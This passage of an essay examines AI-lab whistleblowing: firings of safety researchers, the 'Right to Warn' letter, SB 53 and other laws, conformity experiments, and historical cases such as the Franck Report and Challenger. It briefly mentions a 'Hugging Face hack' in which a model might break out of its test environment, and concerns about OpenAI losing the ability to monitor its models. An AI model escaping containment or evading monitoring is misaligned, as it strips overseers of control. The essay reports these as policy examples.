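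Leopold Aschenbrenner's case at OpenAI is closer to those of 2026. OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what information they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had earlier sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies, and that the company told him this memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

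In another dispute, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

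Google and OpenAI gave mishandling of information as the reason for dismissing Mitchell, Aschenbrenner and, in 2026, the three researchers. Safety and ethics researchers may break such rules more often than other staff because their work involves sensitive material and outside experts. An employer that wants to remove one of them for another reason can therefore easily find a breach. Separating these explanations would require comparing these cases with how the company treats employees who leak information unrelated to safety. If it dismisses them just as readily, there is less reason to suspect retaliation.

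These cases show what employees can lose by objecting, but they are weak evidence of how likely that loss is, because people who object and keep their jobs rarely make the news.

### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

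1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares that a person has already earned.
2. To provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism in which current and former staff can raise concerns with those bodies or in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
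4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

No leading lab has clearly met all four commitments that "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter, asks AI companies to make. Anthropic has gone furthest on the first, which is not to bar criticism over risk-related concerns, by promising to limit non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI met much of that commitment when it released most former staff from such agreements in 2024.

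The companies have only partly met the second request. Anthropic and OpenAI have anonymous channels for staff, and the law now requires the largest developers in California to have one. But reports made through these channels go to the company's own officers and directors, so an employee who wants to reach a regulator or an independent expert still has to do so separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave some support to open criticism, the subject of the third request, by endorsing the July 2026 petition their staff had signed. Colleagues also backed Jacob Coxon publicly without any known punishment. It is less clear whether OpenAI still meets this request, because that depends on why it dismissed the three researchers in October.

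No leading lab appears to have accepted the fourth request. This is understandable, because any employee could decide that other routes had failed and then publish details useful to competitors or to people planning an attack. An independent body permitted to receive confidential information would reduce this risk while still giving employees somewhere to take their concerns. An embedded evaluator could partly fill that role, provided staff may speak to it freely.

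### Whether staff know and trust the reporting channels

Companies' promises about reporting vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the risk-management work of Campos and colleagues. One criterion was speak-up culture. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% on it, mainly for anonymous reporting and clear procedures. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and most of the rest scored 10% or less.

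OpenAI scored 25% because its framework included a whistleblower policy but did not promise that the company wouldn't retaliate. The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and OpenAI had already published a separate policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation, so its low score partly reflects where it put the promise. The study also can't show whether a company with a high score follows its policies.

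In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, reports that OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI was watching that had done so. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that some companies have since become more open, but that one sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked its employees whether they wanted internal whistleblowing channels.

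Publishing a policy helps only if employees know about it and believe it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. *Call on AI Companies* describes another who expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. This fits leogao's description of worried colleagues at OpenAI who felt sidelined and left. A rule against retaliation does little for such people, because they would struggle to prove that a dull assignment or a missed promotion was a punishment.

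Interviews show that distrust exists but not how common it is, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may be unusually unhappy. To get a wider view, AIWI has designed an anonymous survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls how people reach the survey, asks simple questions that only an insider could answer, and removes responses that look inconsistent or dishonest.

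These checks can establish that respondents work where they say they do, but not that they are typical. If 1,000 of 10,000 employees distrusted their company's channels, and 20% of them replied but only 5% of everyone else did, distrustful employees would make up 31% of the 650 answers but only 10% of the staff. A small sample would also add random error. The results would be much more informative if a company let AIWI send the survey to every employee, or to a random sample, and published the response rate.

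### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect staff in particular industries, such as railways and food. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the remaining protections as a patchwork of state laws, court decisions and company policies. California's SB 53 is the main law written for AI companies. The table compares it with the European rules and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

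| | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| European Union rules | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
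| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to deal with a specific danger from AI | Congress, the Justice Department or other authorities, or their own managers |

SB 53 bans retaliation and also forbids developers from using contracts to stop these employees from reporting. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This would help someone who broke a minor rule but believes the company was really punishing them for giving a warning.

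SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. But the law doesn't cover most of a lab's staff. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on a product, for example, may not count as responsible for assessing such risks.

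A 2019 European Union directive protects whistleblowers in many areas of law, and since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. If an employer takes action that harms an employee who made a report, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But these rules may do little for employees in the United States, because those who lose their jobs will usually have to rely on American employment law.

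British law matters for Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Workers must normally report to their employer or an official body first, and they face stricter conditions if they go to the press.

### Dangerous but legal

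Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule, but few rules cover the technology AI companies are developing. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face hack as an example. If an employee had realised beforehand that the model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them, because running a badly isolated test isn't obviously illegal. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

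SB 53 partly closes this gap because it protects warnings about some dangers even when no one has broken a law. But it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee's warning that a model would hack one company might not meet that threshold.

The employee could instead argue that the company had broken SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a test or safeguard in the framework could be a violation. An employee's protection therefore depends partly on rules the employer writes. If a company removes a strict promise from its framework, an employee who reports that the company has stopped keeping that promise has less legal protection, even though the danger is the same.

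SB 53 protects a warning only if it goes to a recipient listed in the law, and the list doesn't include METR, Greenblatt or any other outside researcher. Korbak, Wang and Balesni could argue that OpenAI punished them for concerns they had raised with managers, if those concerns were about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. The law would not protect them merely for discussing the same concerns with an evaluator. Federal trade-secrets law similarly lets people give secrets in confidence only to the government or a lawyer, and only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't help someone worried about lawful conduct.

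Lawmakers have already drafted bills that would protect employees who report dangers that break no law. A 2025 Colorado bill would have covered activities that pose a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law", as quoted in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025). Grassley's federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring an imminent catastrophe. Under Grassley's bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

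A broad standard has drawbacks. An employee can be honestly wrong about a danger, and the company may then have to spend time and money defending a reasonable decision. Wider protection for disclosures also makes secrets more likely to spread. The federal bill limits these risks by requiring a reasonable belief and by protecting reports to managers and public authorities, but not posts on social media. It therefore would not protect employees who go to journalists or who tell an outside evaluator more than their employer allows.

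Senator Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill has supporters in both parties and that 22 groups wrote in its favour to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

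Congress could also weaken the existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace state safety laws for the most powerful models with federal rules, according to the office of one of the bill's authors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). An earlier discussion draft of the bill included whistleblower protections. If the final version overrode SB 53 without keeping equivalent protections, AI company employees in California would lose their main legal defence.

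Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That may help a whistleblower law pass, but any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

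## Whether speaking up depends on character or on circumstances

Better whistleblower laws would make it safer to object, but they would help few people if only those with unusual characters ever object. The argument that only exceptional people can have influence implies that people who speak up differ from their colleagues in some lasting way, and that few others would speak up if it were easier. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly in short experiments on students. Workplace research is less tightly controlled, but it covers real jobs and real punishment.

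### A request to mislead friends

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, gave 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam the chance to obey, refuse or report an unethical request. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an earlier study in Rome, in which six people had spent time unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had carried on when two asked them to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading their friends to sign up, without mentioning the harmful effects.

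The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes to think and another seven to write. The room with the computer also held a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a university ethics committee. The Rome study was fictional, but the students believed it was real. Another 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they and a typical student would do.

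| | What the 149 students did | What the 138 others said they would do | What the 138 expected of a typical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the experimenter | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

The lab employees who privately promise to raise the alarm in an emergency are probably sincere, but most of the students who expected to report the experimenter presumably were too. Guesses about what a typical student would do were also far too optimistic, so asking other people how a prospective insider would behave may help less in an unfamiliar situation than it did with the charity flowers.

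The researchers measured six broad personality traits, including honesty, conscientiousness and openness to experience, and how much weight each student gave to other people's gains. None of these measures clearly distinguished between the students who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported the experimenter. However, only 14 students reported him, so a comparison with the 114 who obeyed could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a personality trait. Bocchiaro and colleagues accept that a bigger sample and better-chosen measures might have revealed differences.

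A later experiment did find a relevant trait, right-wing authoritarianism, which is a tendency to submit to established authority. In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) tested 600 students in six versions of a situation in which an authority behaved unjustly. Students low in the trait were more willing to disobey, but disobedience also depended on the situation. The same researchers had found much less obedience in *Defying unjust authority* (2010), where an experimenter told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person and only 30% did so to the end.

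The Amsterdam students also showed that refusing and reporting are separate acts. Nine of the 14 who reported the experimenter had first written the message he wanted. Most of those who refused took little further interest in what was happening, and Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that they may not have realised they could do more. Some employees who turn down a dangerous task might also report it, without being any braver, if they knew where to go.

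### The effect of one ally

Solomon Asch studied whether people would contradict a group about something they could plainly see (*Opinions and Social Pressure*, 1955). He had students say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each of the 123 students tested sat among six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, these others all gave the same wrong answer, and the students gave that answer too 36.8% of the time. People make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time when nobody misleads them.

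Part of this result supports the view that character matters. About a quarter of the students never gave in, some gave in nearly every time, and each student tended to behave the same way throughout. Many of the independent students had doubts but recovered from them. Others came to think the group was right but still felt obliged to report what they saw.

But a small change in the situation had a large effect. When one other person in the room answered correctly, students made only a quarter as many errors. Their error rate also fell, to 9%, when one person dissented by choosing a line that was further off than the group's choice.

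We can use these figures to roughly compare finding tougher people with giving ordinary people an ally. Since a quarter of the students never gave in, the rest must have given wrong answers about 49% of the time. If half the students had never given in and the others had still erred at that rate, the overall error rate would have been about 25%. Giving students one honest ally lowered the actual rate to about 9%.

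Students also made more errors after losing an ally, especially if the ally switched sides. In one version, a partner answered honestly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 students made no errors. The partner then joined the majority, and the students began to give in about as often as people who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. By analogy, a concerned employee who comes to accept the company's view may discourage colleagues more than one who resigns, though nobody has tested this in an AI lab.

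The students didn't recognise these influences. Those with a partner denied that he had made them independent, and those who gave in underestimated how often they had. This supports the commenter Jason's suspicion that people overlook how much others affect them.

Asch's result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%. They also asked political questions. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, but only 29% did when the group said no. Across five such questions, the group's answer shifted agreement by an average of 38 percentage points.

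Franzen and Mader also measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to resisting the group, and they want to see that result repeated. They used just two questions for each personality trait, so they could have missed real differences. Even so, an AI company or a funder would have trouble picking out independent people with a questionnaire like this.

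### How large a minority has to be

An ally helps someone hold out against a group, but changing what the group does may take many more people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

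The researchers then added people who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. In five groups, this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group and failed every time, with an average of only 6% of the other members using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched. In one pair of otherwise similar groups, a single additional committed person made the difference.

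The concerned minority at AI companies looks smaller than 25%. By Andrew Trask's count, fewer than one in ten Anthropic employees had signed the July 2026 petition on the evening it appeared, and signing once takes much less commitment than the minorities in the study by Centola and colleagues showed. Reaching a quarter of a single team is more realistic. If the same threshold applied, five people could be enough in a team of 20, but the researchers warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Rapid hiring could also push the minority back below the threshold before a new habit spread.

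A more important difference between naming a face and adopting a safety measure is that the members had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others used it, and no manager could overrule them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to safety culture, such as whether a team expects its members to mention failed tests, than to safety practice. If a committed quarter of a team made it normal to report failures, the others would have a reason to do the same. Persuading them to accept a costly delay in releasing a model would be harder, and an executive could still release it anyway.

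### From students to AI researchers

The students in these experiments risked little more than embarrassment or a few euros. An OpenAI employee might be risking shares worth more than $1 million, a visa or a career. In this respect, the experiments probably make speaking up look easier than it is.

Other differences point the opposite way. AI researchers know their subject and can wait, collect evidence and talk to friends before they object. Those who joined a company to make it safer also start out more concerned than an average student. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covers 48 articles published since 2004. In one experiment, people whom the experimenters had made to feel powerful were better at resisting a majority. In another, about torture, people with strong moral convictions were also better at resisting. A highly valued researcher who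 is sure that a release is wrong has both advantages.

But conviction doesn't always lead to action. The review also describes an experiment with 93 vegetarians and vegans, who avoided signing a petition for vegan food when most people around them had refused. An employee could likewise worry about AI for years without ever being the first to say so in a meeting.

The largest difference may be that Asch's students could see the right answer, whereas nobody can look at an AI model and see how dangerous it will be. When the answer is uncertain, colleagues' opinions are evidence, and a person who moves towards them may be reasoning well. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment with 90 people in which a cash prize for accuracy made participants conform less on an easy eyewitness task but more on a difficult one. People who badly want to be right about a hard question may rely more on the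 group. If so, conscientious employees could be especially open to influence at a company where most colleagues think the risks are acceptable.

The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many AI employees would speak up. The effect of an ally is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the task being judging lines or the participants being students. An ally should matter at least as much when the answer is unclear and people have more reason to doubt their own judgement.

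### Silence and reporting at work

Studies of employees avoid some of these problems. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined results from 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Some of the studies asked people whether they would report wrongdoing, and others looked at whether they had. The characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people intended to report than to whether they did. A test that identifies applicants who intend to speak up would therefore be worse at identifying those who will.

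Whistleblowing is rare compared with ordinary silence. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Many feared that people would think badly of them and that their working relationships would suffer. These harms are much milder than dismissal, and a law against retaliation would do little to prevent them.

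James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), describe unwritten rules that employees follow about when it is safe to speak, such as not embarrassing the boss in public and not going over the boss's head. Someone who learned these rules under one manager may keep following them under another who would welcome criticism. That person's timidity looks like character but comes from earlier circumstances. An AI lab that hires experienced people from large technology companies probably hires some who learned to keep quiet there and still do.

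How whistleblowers are treated also depends heavily on other people. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that whistleblowers suffered more retaliation when colleagues, supervisors or top managers were hostile, when the wrongdoer was powerful, and when the wrongdoing was serious. Their pay and length of service often made no clear difference. This is discouraging for senior AI researchers who expect their position to protect them, since the most serious objections almost by definition involve powerful people.

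The review also includes Norwegian research in which three out of four municipal workers report serious misconduct, presumably when they come across it. Norway has strong legal protection against dismissal, and its managers are relatively close to their staff. Norwegian researchers also count telling a supervisor as whistleblowing, so the figure isn't comparable with the 9% in Amsterdam. Still, exceptional bravery is unlikely to explain it. Most workers there seem willing to take a modest step when it is fairly safe.

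These findings call for caution because 26 of the 34 studies included participants from the United States, and most of the research looked at people only once. A study may therefore show that hostility and retaliation go together without showing which came first.

### Speaking once and keeping going

The Amsterdam students could report the experimenter by filling in one form. But an AI company employee who wants better tests may have to spend months arguing for them to a series of managers while doing another job. Tomek Korbak, for example, says he spent months warning OpenAI that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

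*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest view of what such persistence involves. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with at least about 6,000 employees. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the interviews may leave out some of the worst experiences. The interviewees dealt mainly with problems such as unfair treatment of different groups, but they faced the same kind of task as a safety researcher who needs a product team to change its plans.

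Most product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, so open opposition was seldom the main obstacle. But they had a launch date to meet, and their managers judged them on revenue or the number of users. They would often accept suggestions early in a project, but many teams first asked for advice close to the launch, when the same suggestions meant a delay. One former employee said that arguing loudly for "more brakes" was risky because the company's process had no place for it.

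The interviewees succeeded mainly through tact. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she wanted to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence in a team before presenting his results. Neel Nanda's advice to safety teams at Google DeepMind is similar. Tact is different from the courage to defy a group, and a person may have much more of one than the other.

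Persistence also depends on relationships, which companies often break up. One intern had three bosses in three months because of reorganisations, and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. An employee who has spent a year winning a manager's trust can suddenly lose that ally. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the members who moved to other research groups may have lost some of this support even if they kept doing safety work.

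The strain can drive out capable people. A man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected to be the one to find a problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He said companies put this pressure on people who are often too junior to make such decisions. Several interviewees thought the burden was heavier for people from marginalised groups, and some mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

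The health of people who keep pressing until they go outside the organisation can suffer. In *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018) compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with several other groups, including 135 people with similar backgrounds, and found that severe mental health problems were much more common among the whistleblowers. All of them had first complained inside their organisations, without effect, according to Tilburg University's *The psychological cost of whistleblowing* (2018). About 45% had anxiety, depression or other symptoms at a clinical level, about 80% described very negative effects on their work and pay, and almost half described the same for family life. People who had blown the whistle many years earlier had symptoms as bad as those of recent whistleblowers (Medical Xpress, 2018).

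Because the study included only 27 people, the true rate of clinical symptoms could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The study also doesn't show how healthy these people were before they spoke up. And it leaves out everyone whose manager listened and fixed the problem, so it describes the harm from a long, failed attempt, not from raising a concern in general. But an insider who keeps raising a concern that the company ignores will end up making that kind of attempt.

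Persisting might therefore require a rarer character than speaking up once. But people who last will look exceptional even if they aren't. Suppose 100 equally resilient employees begin pressing for a safer release process, and each month 10% of those remaining give up, change teams or leave. After a year 28 are left, and after two years only eight. An observer might credit those eight with unusual strength, although only chance separated them from the rest. Better support that halved the monthly losses to 5% would leave 54 after one year and 29 after two.

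Ali and colleagues warn against relying on individuals and prefer collective action and changes to the organisation. A few of their interviewees worked at companies that had begun to require an assessment of possible harms at the start of every project, with a committee to review sensitive projects. Most of those interviewees liked the arrangement. The product team has to answer the questions whether or not anyone feels brave enough to ask them, and an employee with doubts can raise them while the plan is still easy to change.

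## When employee pressure has worked in other organisations

Most disputes between AI companies and their staff are recent, and the companies keep many of the facts private. Older cases in other organisations are better documented, and enough time has passed to see which gains lasted.

### Health insurance for same-sex partners

The best-documented success is a campaign by gay, lesbian and bisexual employees at large American companies for health insurance that covered their partners. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and company plans used to cover an employee's husband or wife but not a same-sex partner, whom the employee couldn't legally marry. According to PBS, the first private employer to cover same-sex partners was *The Village Voice*, a New York newspaper, in 1982. *Working It Out* (Raeburn, 2004) found that no major corporation did so in 1990. CNN Money (2006)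 reported that 263 of the Fortune 500, the US companies with the highest revenue, offered the benefit by June 2006, up from 28 ten years earlier. The Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group, put the share at 66% in 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

The sociologist Nicole Raeburn surveyed 94 companies and interviewed 69 employee groups. She found that most companies that adopted the benefit did so only after a group of their own employees pressed for it. *LGBTQ Employee Groups* (Githens and Aragon, 2007) gives her count of such groups at the 1,000 largest companies: two in 1980, ten in 1989 and 69 in 1998.

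A group could start with very few people. In 1994, Alice McKeage and Rob Matras risked their jobs by coming out to their employer, Ford, and asking for the same recognition as other employee groups. A year later, Ford had a gay employees' group. Many groups let people join confidentially. Once a company recognised a group, its members could use company email, look for executives willing to sponsor them, and learn from campaigners at other firms. Members argued that partner insurance was equal pay for equal work and would help the company recruit and keep staff.

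In *Effects of Movements and Opportunities on the Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits*, Chuang, Church and Hu followed 933 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1990 and 2002. In their main estimate, companies with an employee group adopted the benefit at almost ten times the rate of companies without one. For example, if 2% of companies without a group adopted it in a given year, about 18% of those with a group would. The rate was only about five times as high where a few local advocacy organisations received a larger share of donations, perhaps because strong campaigners outside a company can partly substitute for a group inside it.

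A company willing to recognise a gay employees' group may already have been close to offering the benefit. Chuang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to check. Their result is still much stronger evidence than a list of famous victories, because their study includes companies where nothing happened.

They also found that moral arguments had no measurable effect on adoption, even though debate about the benefit in national newspapers was more often moral than practical. Companies adopted it faster when other employers had described it as good business. The practical case was strong, since employers told the Human Rights Campaign that the benefit added less than 1% to their total benefit costs (*More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples*, Los Angeles Times).

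Companies also copied one another. Levi Strauss and Silicon Graphics were the first in the Fortune 500 to adopt domestic-partner health benefits, in 1992, and Microsoft, Apple and several others followed in 1993. In a 2008 study, the management researchers Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford found that when companies known for resisting activists adopted the benefits, more cautious firms took it as a sign that the practice had become normal. Other companies could dismiss an adopter that had a reputation for giving in to activists. In 2000, Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler announced the benefits together, so none of them stood out as a target for a boycott like the one the Southern Baptist Convention had called against Disney.

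Executives seldom gave their employees credit. Githens and Aragon report that the executives Raeburn interviewed played down or ignored the activists' role and said the decision simply made business sense. Dario Amodei's silence about staff pressure fits this pattern. Raeburn also found that the business explanation discouraged campaigners, who saw less reason to push for a change that seemed inevitable.

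Most of the gains lasted, though a new owner could cancel them. Exxon revoked Mobil's partner benefits when it took over the company in 1999, according to Knowledge at Wharton. KFF found in *Has Marriage Equality for LGBTQ People Impacted Access to Domestic Partner Health Benefits?* that 45% of large firms still covered unmarried same-sex partners in 2023, even though same-sex couples could by then get cover by marrying.

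### Tempered radicals

Many of these campaigners fit what the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called "tempered radicals" in a 1995 paper. Tempered radicals are committed to their organisation and want to stay and do their jobs well, but they also want to change it because its culture conflicts with a cause they believe in. An AI researcher who admires her colleagues but fears what they are building is in much the same position.

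Tempered radicals usually work through small wins, which are limited changes worth having in themselves that also show who will help with the next one. They put their cause in terms the employer already accepts, as the campaigners did when they presented fairness as a recruitment policy. Some of the technology workers Ali and colleagues interviewed did the same by avoiding the word "ethics".

Colleagues may find a tempered radical too critical, while fellow campaigners outside may think the same person has sold out. Meyerson and Scully also warn against putting a cause off until one is senior enough to act on it, because by then the commitment may have faded. Joe Rogero and Holly Elmore see the same danger in working at an AI lab. Regular contact with people who share the cause is a partial defence, and the employee groups provided that contact.

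But an employee group can become an end in itself. Githens and Aragon write that when researchers asked members of such groups what they had achieved, many talked about the group's founding or pointed to its existence. Some companies recognised groups but forbade them to lobby executives. A safety discussion channel at an AI lab could likewise let worried employees talk to each other without giving them any influence.

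### The atomic scientists in 1945

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago the next day, and a committee of seven scientists there wrote a response.

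*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also argued that, even if international control was hopeless, the United States would gain by delaying the moment when other countries learned that the bomb worked, because an arms race would then begin in earnest.

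The committee's chairman, the Nobel laureate James Franck, took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton had added a covering note objecting that the scientists ignored the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. On 16 June, the Interim Committee's panel of scientific advisers, which included Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (Scientific Panel, 1945). Arms Control Wonk (2011) concludes that Stimson and his advisers found the Franck Report's proposals unpersuasive. If so, a meeting with Stimson might have changed nothing.

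Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed with him. They included an assistant director, the head of the biology division and the physicist Eugene Wigner, but also many research assistants and junior chemists. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium.

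The petition was dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic bomb test. Szilard sent it through official channels, where the project's head, General Groves, held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation, though the lists don't prove this.

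The scientists had more success after the war. Like Joseph Rotblat, they gained influence only once they could speak outside the project. Members of Franck's committee helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and scientists from the project campaigned publicly against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. In 1946, Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead.

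### The night before the *Challenger* launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, came much closer to stopping a decision when they opposed launching *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments. Cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal, which could let hot gas escape.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, the engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had leaked past a seal on that flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next:

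1. In a conference call that began at about 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch.
2. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the evidence. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April.
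3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
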